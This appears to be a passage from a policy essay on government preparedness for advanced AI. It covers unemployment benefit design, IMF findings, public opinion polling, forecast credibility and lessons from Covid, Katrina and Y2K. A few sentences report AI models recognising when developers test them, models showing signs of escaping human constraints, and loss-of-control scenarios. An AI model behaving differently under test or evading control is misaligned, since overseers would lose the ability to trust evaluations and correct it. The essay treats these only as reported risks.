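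A government can send money quickly only through a system that already exists. Britain announced its Covid furlough scheme, which paid most of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, on 20 March 2020 and opened it for claims a month later. It could move that fast because employers had been reporting wages to the tax authority every payday under a reform that began in 2013. The United States had no such system for benefits. Congress gave every claimant the same extra $600 a week, largely because many states' old computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's former pay, and some claimants received more than they had earned at work. Government auditors later estimated that fraud in the pandemic unemployment programmes cost $100 billion to $135 billion.

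The two sides of this dispute are mostly talking about different things. Governments can wait for evidence before deciding how much to pay and to whom, but they can't wait to start on the payroll records, identity checks and computer systems a new benefit would need, because those take years to build. These would also be useful in an ordinary recession, which makes the objection about wasted money much weaker.

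### Benefits that rise automatically

A legislature can also decide in advance that benefits will become more generous when unemployment rises, so that no new vote is needed. Canada already does this region by region. Where unemployment is at or below 6%, a worker needs 700 hours of work to qualify. Above 13%, the requirement drops to 420 hours, and claimants can receive benefits for longer.

The advantage is clearest beside the alternative. After the financial crisis of 2008, the US Congress voted for extra weeks of benefits several times, and for about seven weeks in the summer of 2010 the extension lapsed while politicians argued. The country also has an automatic programme, called Extended Benefits, which adds up to 13 weeks. Under its standard rule, it starts in a state when both of these conditions hold:

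- At least 5% of the workers covered by insurance are claiming benefits.
- That rate is at least 1.2 times its average over the same weeks of the previous two years.

The rule suits a recession better than a lasting change. If AI pushed the rate to 6% and kept it there, the ratio would fall to 1 after two years and the extra weeks would stop, even though as many people would still be out of work. Congress ran into this problem after 2008 and temporarily let states compare with three years instead of two. The rate also counts only people claiming benefits, so it would miss graduates who never got a job and people who had used up their benefits. As an alternative, some states use the general unemployment rate, which includes both groups if they are still looking for work.

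An automatic rule designed for AI would therefore need to stay in effect while unemployment is high and provide some support for people without a work record. Such a rule could be expensive if unemployment rose permanently, so a legislature might want to guarantee the first year or two and vote again after that, which would still give it time to think.

### What the IMF measures

Georgieva's October assessment found "no apparent impact on the job market" overall. That fits the American payroll data, in which people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of workers, so a serious problem for them barely changes the total. But she also cites IMF research showing that employers' demand for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen by about 10% in Asia and the Pacific. The IMF estimates that AI could affect around 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies. These figures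 include jobs where AI would make people more productive, so they are not forecasts of job losses.

Georgieva recommends unemployment insurance, retraining and flexible labour markets. She also wants governments to re-examine their medium-term budgets with AI in mind, and warns that high debt will force hard choices. Most economists would have given much the same advice about globalisation, and it includes little on how long benefits should last or what a country should do if wages fall permanently.

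The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores 174 economies in four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Georgieva uses it to show that advanced economies are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income ones. The index helps identify countries that may miss out on AI's benefits.

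The index is a much less useful guide to whether a country could cope with AI's effects. The United States scores close to the top, yet fewer than a third of its unemployed people receive unemployment insurance. The index does not measure how quickly a benefits office could pay millions of new claims, or how much a government's revenue depends on wages. Better digital infrastructure may even bring job losses sooner, because companies can adopt AI faster.

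### What if the AI boom ends in a slump?

Public finances could also suffer if forecasts of AI prove too optimistic. Georgieva expects investment in AI to exceed what was spent on building the railways, the electricity grid and the internet, and much of it now depends on borrowing. Over two years, the largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds (the debt of borrowers that lenders consider fairly safe) rose from less than 1% to 10%.

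The companies' finances are also circular, because cloud companies invest in AI developers, which then pay them for computing power. If a developer's revenue falls short, its cloud supplier can lose both an investment and a customer. Georgieva warns that in a severe case losses could spread through these connections and then around the world, because investors in many countries own AI assets. A major cyberattack could also start the fall by destroying confidence.

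This could happen even if the technology works. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies after 2000, even as internet use grew every year. AI could similarly be as useful as its developers expect but take ten years longer to pay for its data centres. The economy would then be in trouble because so many investors had believed the forecast dates, even though the people who doubted those dates were right.

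A slump would reduce tax revenue just as more people needed benefits. American individual income tax receipts fell by about a fifth between the 2001 and 2003 fiscal years, partly because share prices fell and partly because Congress cut taxes. A government counting on revenue from an AI boom would be in a particularly weak position. Georgieva recommends limiting the damage with existing rules on banks' capital and on how much they can lend to one group of borrowers. Automatic unemployment benefits would also help, since builders and engineers who lost their jobs on cancelled data centres would qualify under the same rules as office workers replaced by AI.

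## Does the public understand what may be coming?

Elected governments find it easier to pay for benefit systems, stockpiles and inspectors when voters want them. Surveys about AI measure whether people use it, what they know about its abilities, how worried they are, and when they expect large changes, but news reports often merge these measures. High use does not imply approval, and people who worry a lot may still expect little to change.

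### Use and knowledge

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. In the survey, 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the question's wording in between. About a quarter used one every day. Searching for information was the most common purpose, and 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work.

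Use of generative AI varies widely between countries. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that about a third of people aged 16 to 74 used it in 2025, with national figures ranging from 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark. *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, by Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher of the Reuters Institute, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Japan, Argentina and Britain, and found that weekly use had nearly doubled in a year, from 18% to 34%.

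These figures are weak evidence of what people know about AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may never have seen an AI agent do several days of programming. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found in a June 2025 Pew survey that 95% of Americans had heard at least a little about AI, but a person who had seen one headline could truthfully say that. Few surveys test whether people know what the best systems can do.

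### What worries people

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". The share who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, just after ChatGPT appeared. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, while AI has improved a great deal.

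The wording may explain some of this. "Daily life" probably makes people think of chatbots and fake videos more than of weapons or AI systems outside anyone's control, so what they fear could have changed even though the total stayed steady. Gottfried and colleagues asked more specific questions and found that 63% of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly, 2% said too slowly, and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure.

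Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Weak hiring of young office workers could be one reason for this gap, though the survey did not test that.

Americans are also unusually worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025. In South Korea, only 16% were more concerned than excited. Most of the detailed polling is American, so it is a poor guide to what a South Korean or Nigerian government could persuade its voters to accept.

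### What the public expects, and when

The best comparison with specialists comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the American public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The table combines results from two 2026 surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

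| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 (median, in human working time) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI will complete 8-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Size of AI's impact by 2040, on a 10-point scale (average) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
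| Share who expect AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42% |

On the impact scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

The public is more pessimistic than the experts about AI's overall effect, but it expects a smaller impact and thinks a major disaster is less likely. Many people seem to expect a moderately important technology that makes life somewhat worse, so the worry that Pew measures is mostly not a fear of advanced AI arriving soon.

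The public's near-term forecast was about as good as the experts'. In April 2026 the best model could manage 1.5-hour tasks, and the public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours. Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May. But the public's median date for 8 hours was 2037. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes only 1.4 doublings, so that date implies one doubling about every seven years. These are medians from separate questions, so few individuals may hold both views. Even so, the public as a group seems to have recognized how fast AI was improving in 2026 but expected progress to nearly stop afterward.

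*AI Warnings Demand Public Control* (Teige, 2026), commenting on METR's November measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the length of tasks AI can complete was still growing, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace also holds at the 80% standard, AI would have gone from 3.1-hour tasks to 8-hour tasks in about five months, by October 2026. The experts' forecast of 2030 would then also be far too late. They made a similar mistake about mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

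The public's date looks more reasonable for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's tests with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times what Google measured in its own. Someone who judges AI by what it does unaided in a real office will reasonably expect a longer wait than someone who judges it by test scores.

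The gap between the public and specialists also disappears on some subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 skilled forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only about 2.5% a year. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public when an AI system would have conscious experiences. Both groups gave a 50% chance by 2050. The public guessed that researchers would give a 50% chance by 2034, but the researchers gave 25%, so people may think experts' forecasts are more dramatic than they are.

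LEAP probably makes the public look better informed than it is. Its public group is weighted to match the population but consists largely of keen participants in earlier studies, and people who enjoy forecasting surveys are likely to follow the news more closely than most.

### Does worry affect votes?

Before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, pollsters got very different answers about AI's importance to voters depending on how they asked. When AP-NORC let people choose several issues, 35% counted AI among the most important for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the Iran war, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts had to pick a single top priority for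 Congress, and 1% chose AI. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan also found AI at the bottom of the list, again with 1%, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

On the same day, though, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. In these contests they did not have to rank AI against the cost of living, and they could see what they were voting on. They also cared about electricity bills and water use, so the results do not measure feelings about AI alone. Some people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works.

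Voters rarely face a choice about preparedness as simple as whether to block a data centre. Blocking one mostly moves it elsewhere, and doesn't produce better unemployment insurance or more AI inspectors. Support for more general action is broad. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults in September, 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development. But a politician who ignored this support would apparently lose few votes. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a Punchbowl News survey from April, only 6% of senior congressional staffers said AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues.

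Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans had a small lead on handling AI, but Pew Research Center found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party about it. The industry is better organised. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, started with about $100 million and supported candidates from both parties. Large numbers of mildly concerned voters usually have trouble competing with a few donors who care a great deal.

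That could change quickly if many people lost their jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard young union members worry about spending years and borrowing money to learn skills that AI might make worthless. When the moderator of a Newsweek discussion asked what policymakers could offer them, Mamo said he did not think there was a robust set of answers yet.

### What leaders have said

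President Trump's language on AI shifted over the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

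He used to dismiss the danger and now accepts that some exists, but he still opposes strong rules almost as much as before. His speeches also don't reliably predict what his government does. Three months before the "hoax" remark, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models. Civil servants who want money for emergency planning could find remarks of his that support their case and others that weaken it.

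The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further in a November essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. The essay does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and it may be partly meant for foreign readers, since China wants a large role in writing international rules. But it makes the subject safer to raise for Chinese officials, who would have to take other governments' calls in a crisis.

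### Do missed forecasts use up trust?

People who predict when advanced AI will arrive may be ignored later if it hasn't arrived by then. Weather services have long faced the same problem, because roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Research is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, roughly the gap between a typical area and a fairly bad one, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they would take shelter. Most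 residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Deaths are better evidence than survey answers, though places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect deaths.

How forecasters phrase a warning also seems to matter. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing false alarms made no clear difference to whether the volunteers followed the advice they were given. Adding the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

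A title like *AI 2027* gives a year without a probability. Even its authors' latest figures leave a 35–65% chance that 2028 will begin without AI that matches top experts. People who remember only the title would count that as a false alarm, even if the forecast was sound. Naam already thinks the story is far too fast, because it implied that AI could complete, with 80% success, tasks more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work.

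AI forecasters also have a harder time than meteorologists showing the public how far to trust their warnings. A tornado warning is over within the hour, and after a few dozen of them people can learn how reliable they are. Advanced AI will arrive only once, if at all, and people will probably disagree about whether it has arrived.

In February 2019 OpenAI raised something like a false alarm when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics cited this for years whenever a company called a model dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos for similar reasons, and this time tests by Britain's AI Security Institute supported the warning. A bank that ignored this warning because of GPT-2 would have started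 patching its software late.

Missed or moving forecast dates do not seem to have affected the wider public much so far. Pew's measure of concern barely changed during the revisions that *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* charts. Most people probably never heard about the revisions. The greater danger is with officials and journalists, who follow forecasts and decide whether the next warning gets attention.

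It would help if forecasters published probabilities and recorded how accurate they turned out to be. Teige, citing the Norwegian forecaster Paal Kvarberg, recommends giving more weight to people who have repeatedly been right, while counting their failures too. Track records are more useful for judging predictions about next year's AI test scores than predictions about disasters. A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant link between the accuracy of people's short-term AI forecasts and how much long-term existential risk they saw.

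### Do warnings serve the companies?

Some critics think the public already has the right attitude and that the problem is the alarm about AI. Klippenstein (2026) argues in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* that talk of extinction brings AI companies publicity and turns AI into a national security matter, too important for ordinary people to interfere with. He recalls that in 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said large companies were stirring up fear because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Klippenstein adds that LeCun and Ng have their own interests, since both favour open models, which licensing would hurt.

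Klippenstein prefers the judgement of American intelligence agencies, whose 2026 threat assessment mentions no extinction or superintelligence and treats AI mostly as something that magnifies existing threats. That is a sensible correction to the headlines but a weak case for doing less, because existing threats that get worse still need bigger defences. The agencies also insist in the assessment that humans keep control of the machines, and the Department of Homeland Security's list of AI problems, which he also cites, includes the spread of chemical and biological knowledge.

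The warnings have worked badly if they were meant as a sales campaign. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says executives' talk of job losses and other dangers fed the anxiety behind the data-centre votes. About six in ten Americans lack confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly. The suspicion about regulation is harder to dismiss. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said some companies in effect tell government "You can regulate us" and then ask it not to do too much.

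The critics are right that the public's caution is reasonable. Someone who doesn't know how a language model works can still see that its makers profit from releasing it, and want someone else to test it first. The polls show that most Americans are in roughly that position. But they seem to be mistaken about how fast AI is advancing, and that matters most for measures that take years to build.

### What people need to know

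Most people do not need a view on whether advanced AI will arrive in 2028 or 2045, as long as they would trust a warning and know how to respond to it. Residents of a flood plain, for example, can respond to a siren without understanding hydrology.

Fraud is the clearest case where individuals need some knowledge, because no agency can check every phone call. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. LEAP's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Knowing that a cloned voice can sound exactly like a daughter in trouble, and hanging up to call her back, protects a family better than knowing what a neural network is. Households also need to know where to find official instructions if a cyberattack takes down payments or hospital computers. Young people choosing a course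 of study should be told that nobody knows which office jobs will last.

Voters need to know roughly how long preparation takes. If they don't, it seems sensible to wait for a crisis before paying for inspectors or a new benefits system.

Specialists can do the rest, including measuring what models can do, setting danger thresholds and tracing attacks. Teige argues that citizens need public institutions to test AI systems on their behalf, because they cannot do it themselves. But this depends on trust, and 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Secrecy, such as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report and the American government's silence about its testing framework, deepens the distrust. A testing agency that published its methods and mistakes, as weather services do with their forecasts, would give people a reason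 to believe it before they had to act on its findings.

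## What do past preparations for foreseen disasters teach?

Governments have often known that a disaster was coming without knowing when or in what form. Before 2020, health officials expected a pandemic, but not the virus that caused Covid-19. Emergency planners in Louisiana expected a hurricane to flood New Orleans, and rehearsed for one a year before Hurricane Katrina. With the year 2000 computer problem, people knew the date but not how much would break. None of these closely resembles advanced AI, but in each case we can compare the preparations with what happened next.

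### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. Yet pandemic influenza had topped Britain's list of risks for more than a decade, and in 2019 the country had a reputation as one of the best prepared in the world.

British officials planned around "reasonable worst-case scenarios", each a severe but plausible version of a danger. They had two for infectious diseases.

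| Year of assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023, Britain had recorded over 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, more than 1,100 times the 2019 planning figure for a new disease other than influenza. That figure was based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which killed 774 people worldwide. The expert committee behind the planning scenario had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or severity of anything beyond a SARS-like outbreak. Hallett considers it a serious error that the health department used SARS as its only model for such a disease, because this implied to everyone else that only influenza could cause a pandemic.

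The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) sums this up as preparing for "the wrong pandemic", but that explains only part of the failure. The influenza scenario had over three and a half times as many deaths as Covid caused, so a country ready for it would have had much of what it needed in 2020. Mengesha and colleagues blame planners for not anticipating that people without symptoms could spread the disease. A good influenza plan should have allowed for this, because Hallett's table of past outbreaks lists infection without symptoms as widespread in every influenza pandemic since 1918.

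Britain was not ready for influenza either. In 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, which found that the country could not cope with a severe one. Peters, in *Lloyd*, reports that the inquiry heard the government had kept the lessons secret from local councils, which would have had to act on many of them. Officials also claimed for years that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for it, received only interim plans from two health agencies, and doubts that a national plan ever existed.

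Britain's most damaging gap was in general capacity, the kind that is useful against many diseases. It had no system it could quickly expand for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected. South Korea built up its testing and tracing after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and used both to hold down deaths in 2020. Britain did have one valuable general capacity, in vaccine research. Scientists at Oxford had already tried a MERS vaccine in people, and they adapted the same method to Covid within weeks.

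Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat until August 2020, told the inquiry that her staff could not have planned for many different pandemics. This is a fair objection to planning for every virus, but diseases spread in only a few ways, such as through the air, by touch or through blood. Her staff could have managed a handful of scenarios covering those routes, and would have learned which capacities were useful in several of them.

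Hallett made ten recommendations. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), the government accepted their general aim but resisted several of the biggest changes.

| Hallett's recommendation | Government's position in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Stop putting a single department in charge of emergencies that affect the whole country | Keep lead departments, with the Cabinet Office as co-leader |
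| Adopt one UK-wide strategy and reassess it at least every three years | No single strategy; a general action plan and a separate plan for each catastrophic risk |
| Hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025, then a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030 |
| Publish the findings within three months of an exercise | Publication may take up to 12 months |
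| Create an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness | No new body; panels of outside experts instead |

The government has a reasonable argument for keeping lead departments, since the energy ministry knows the people who run the power grid. The slow publication is harder to defend after Cygnus.

Hallett also argues that Covid cost vastly more than better preparation would have. That is surely right, but an inquiry into a disaster that happened will always find that preparing for it would have been worth the money. It cannot show how much a government should have spent preparing for all the disasters that seemed equally likely and never came.

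### Did countries with high scores do better?

The Global Health Security Index scored countries on their preparedness in October 2019, just before Covid began to spread, so the pandemic was a rare test of such scores. The United States ranked first with 83.5 out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9.

Goldschmidt's *The Global Health Security Index* (2022) lists six analyses from 2020, all of which found that countries with higher scores on the index were doing worse. Goldschmidt then followed 19 European Union countries and Britain. In July 2020 the correlation between scores and Covid death rates was +0.52, meaning that better-rated countries tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by the end of 2021 it was −0.71. It reversed because the virus had reached some countries later. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of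 the lowest death rates in the group in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later.

The early studies had two other problems. Countries with good laboratories record more of their Covid deaths, and rich countries have more old people, who were much more likely to die of Covid. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for these one at a time. In the raw figures, an extra 10 points on the index was associated with a death rate about 3% higher. Adjusting for uncounted deaths changed this to 7% lower, and also adjusting for age changed it to 10% lower. Only the last result was statistically significant, and only barely.

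Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made similar corrections for 183 countries. They divided each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, by the number it would have had if its people had died of Covid at American rates for their age. Suppose a country with a young population has 50 excess deaths per 100,000 people when American rates would give 25, and one with an old population has 200 when American rates would give 250. The younger country's ratio is 2 and the older country's is 0.8, so the older country did better after adjusting for age, even though its death rate was four times as high.

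By this measure, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, but the correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. The result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Their main analysis also used the index's 2021 edition, which could give countries credit for things they did because of Covid. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index.

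Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, avoided the second problem by using the 2019 scores, and they separated islands from other countries. For a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer deaths. Among islands, the score did not predict excess deaths. Islands had less than a third as many excess deaths on average, and many had kept the virus out by closing their borders, regardless of the state of their hospitals. Boyd and colleagues count Britain, which ranked second, as an island, so their favourable result for other countries does not apply to it.

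It is still unclear whether the preparations saved lives or whether well-run, wealthy countries both score highly and lose fewer people. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries and found that most of the link between high scores and fewer deaths faded when they compared advanced and emerging economies only within their own groups. Ledesma and Boyd both allowed for income and still found a link. Jang's groups were small, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

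Preparation probably helped a little on average, but a country's preparedness rank was a poor guide to how well it would do. In Ledesma's data, government effectiveness was much more closely related to deaths (−0.60) than practising response plans was (−0.12, which could be chance). Springer Nature Communities' *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* defends preparedness scores as a way to find missing capacities that are necessary but not sufficient. They are useful for that, but a high total doesn't prove that a country is ready.

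### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

A disaster exercise can be almost perfectly accurate and still change too little. In July 2004, about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge to rehearse their response to an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. It had winds of 120 miles an hour, pushed water over the levees around New Orleans and forced a million people to leave. Planners estimated that it could kill more than 60,000 people.

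Katrina struck on 29 August 2005 and flooded about 80% of New Orleans. Estimates of deaths range from about 1,400 to 1,800. The toll was far below the planners' estimate, partly because many more people left in time than the planners had expected. Louisiana had improved its arrangements for evacuating people by car after long traffic jams during Hurricane Ivan in September 2004.

The officials had not finished planning for people without cars, who numbered perhaps 100,000 in New Orleans. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) postponed follow-up workshops, in one case because it could not find about $15,000 for travel. In April 2005 Louisiana made its transport department responsible for evacuation transport, but the department had done nothing by the time Katrina arrived. FEMA did not ask for buses to collect stranded people until two days after the storm.

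Rescuers did use some of what the exercise had completed, including plans for moving people from rooftops to collection points and treating them there. So the exercise was worth holding, but finishing the work required someone with money and authority.

Federal planners, meanwhile, focused mostly on terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues note that it was the subject of 12 of the 15 national scenarios that FEMA used for planning, which skewed the list of capacities the country was supposed to build. The scenarios dated from the years after the September 2001 attacks, and like the British officials who used SARS as their model, the American planners relied heavily on a disaster they had already seen. Some capacities would have been useful for both terrorist attacks and natural disasters. For instance, a city needs buses to evacuate people without cars whether it faces a flood or a chemical attack.

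### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs usually range from $300 billion to $600 billion. Private companies paid most of the roughly $100 billion spent in the United States.

The Y2K bug caused very few serious failures. Some British shops could not take card payments in the last days of December 1999, because the card machines' software checked dates a few days ahead, which fell in 2000. The American government lost information from some spy satellites for a few days. The most serious known failure in Britain was at a hospital in Sheffield, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

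A US Senate committee concluded in February 2000 that Y2K repairs had averted a crisis. The economist John Quiggin disagreed in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), arguing that much of the spending was unnecessary. Countries such as Italy and Russia started late and did much less, as did many small businesses and schools, yet they had few serious failures. If the danger had been as great as the warnings suggested, some of them should have suffered badly.

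Defenders of the work reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. A software company that fixed its product for American customers could send the same fix to Italian ones. Engineers had also found many real faults during testing. The comparison is therefore imperfect, but it is still the best evidence available, and it counts against the most expensive parts of the effort.

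Both sides may be right about different parts of the work. Suppose a company has 1,000 programs and can test and repair each for $10,000. Each has a 20% chance of failing if left alone. Each failure would cost $1 million if the program is among the 50 most important and $5,000 if it is among the other 950.

| Programs | Cost of repairs | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 50 important | $0.5 million | $10 million |
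| 950 others | $9.5 million | $0.95 million |
| All 1,000 | $10 million | $10.95 million |

The whole project just about pays for itself, even though the company wasted most of the money. It should have repaired the 50 important programs in advance and waited to see which of the others failed. People would miss this if they debated only whether the project was worthwhile overall.

Politicians have a further reason to neglect prevention, since they have little to show voters when it works. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage.

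Better records would help show whether preparations were useful. A company that logs each fault it finds, and what the fault would have done, has some evidence even if nothing goes wrong later. Backup plans can also be useful in a different emergency. Some managers in New York said the plans they had made for the Year 2000 computer bug helped them recover after the attacks of September 2001.

### Where AI differs

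Britain had about 12 weeks between the first reports from Wuhan and its national lockdown on 23 March 2020, and it built much of its testing capacity after the lockdown began. An AI system that can copy itself or attack many computers at once might leave a government only days to respond, so capacity built after the crisis began would help much less. Building capacity late would matter less for job losses, which build up slowly enough for a government to adjust its response.

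Companies own most of the systems and expertise that a government would need in an AI emergency. In a pilot study of crisis capabilities, Mengesha and colleagues judged that those involving private AI infrastructure tended to be less available to governments. They also judged that governments could already do some of what a biological or cyber emergency would require, but were much less ready for a loss of control over AI. They considered 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated to be indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios, so a government with only 11 of those 12 might still fail. These ratings are the judgements of a small research team and cover only 13 of 65 capabilities, so they give reason to look for gaps but do not reliably measure them.

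Unlike hurricanes or viruses, criminals using AI can study a country's defences and plan a way round them, and AI models increasingly recognise when developers are testing them. Exercises for AI are therefore more useful when a skilled opponent reacts to each move than when they follow a fixed script. Publishing the findings is also riskier than for natural hazards. Hallett wants a single archive of plans and exercise reports open to everyone involved in emergency planning. For AI, that archive would have to leave out some details of unfixed weaknesses. But keeping everything secret would repeat the mistake of Exercise Cygnus, because local councils and hospitals can't correct problems they haven't heard about.

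Planners also have much less history for AI than for pandemics or hurricanes. They can use past pandemics and hurricanes to estimate roughly how often to expect another, but the AI incidents of 2026 are few and mostly small.

Unlike storms and viruses, AI has developers who can test a model, change it or hold it back before anyone is hurt. The year 2000 repairs show that companies will spend heavily to fix a danger in their own systems when they face a fixed deadline and would suffer from their own failures. AI developers have no such deadline, and much of the harm from a failure could fall on other people. A law that made developers pay for that harm, as the SAFE AI Act would in some cases, would give them more reason to prevent it.

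## How can governments plan without knowing the date?

Unlike the programmers who repaired computers before the year 2000, governments preparing for advanced AI have no fixed date to work back from. If they design the best possible plan for the most likely date, it may fail badly if the forecast is wrong. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) quotes a description of this kind of planning as "dancing on the top of a needle".

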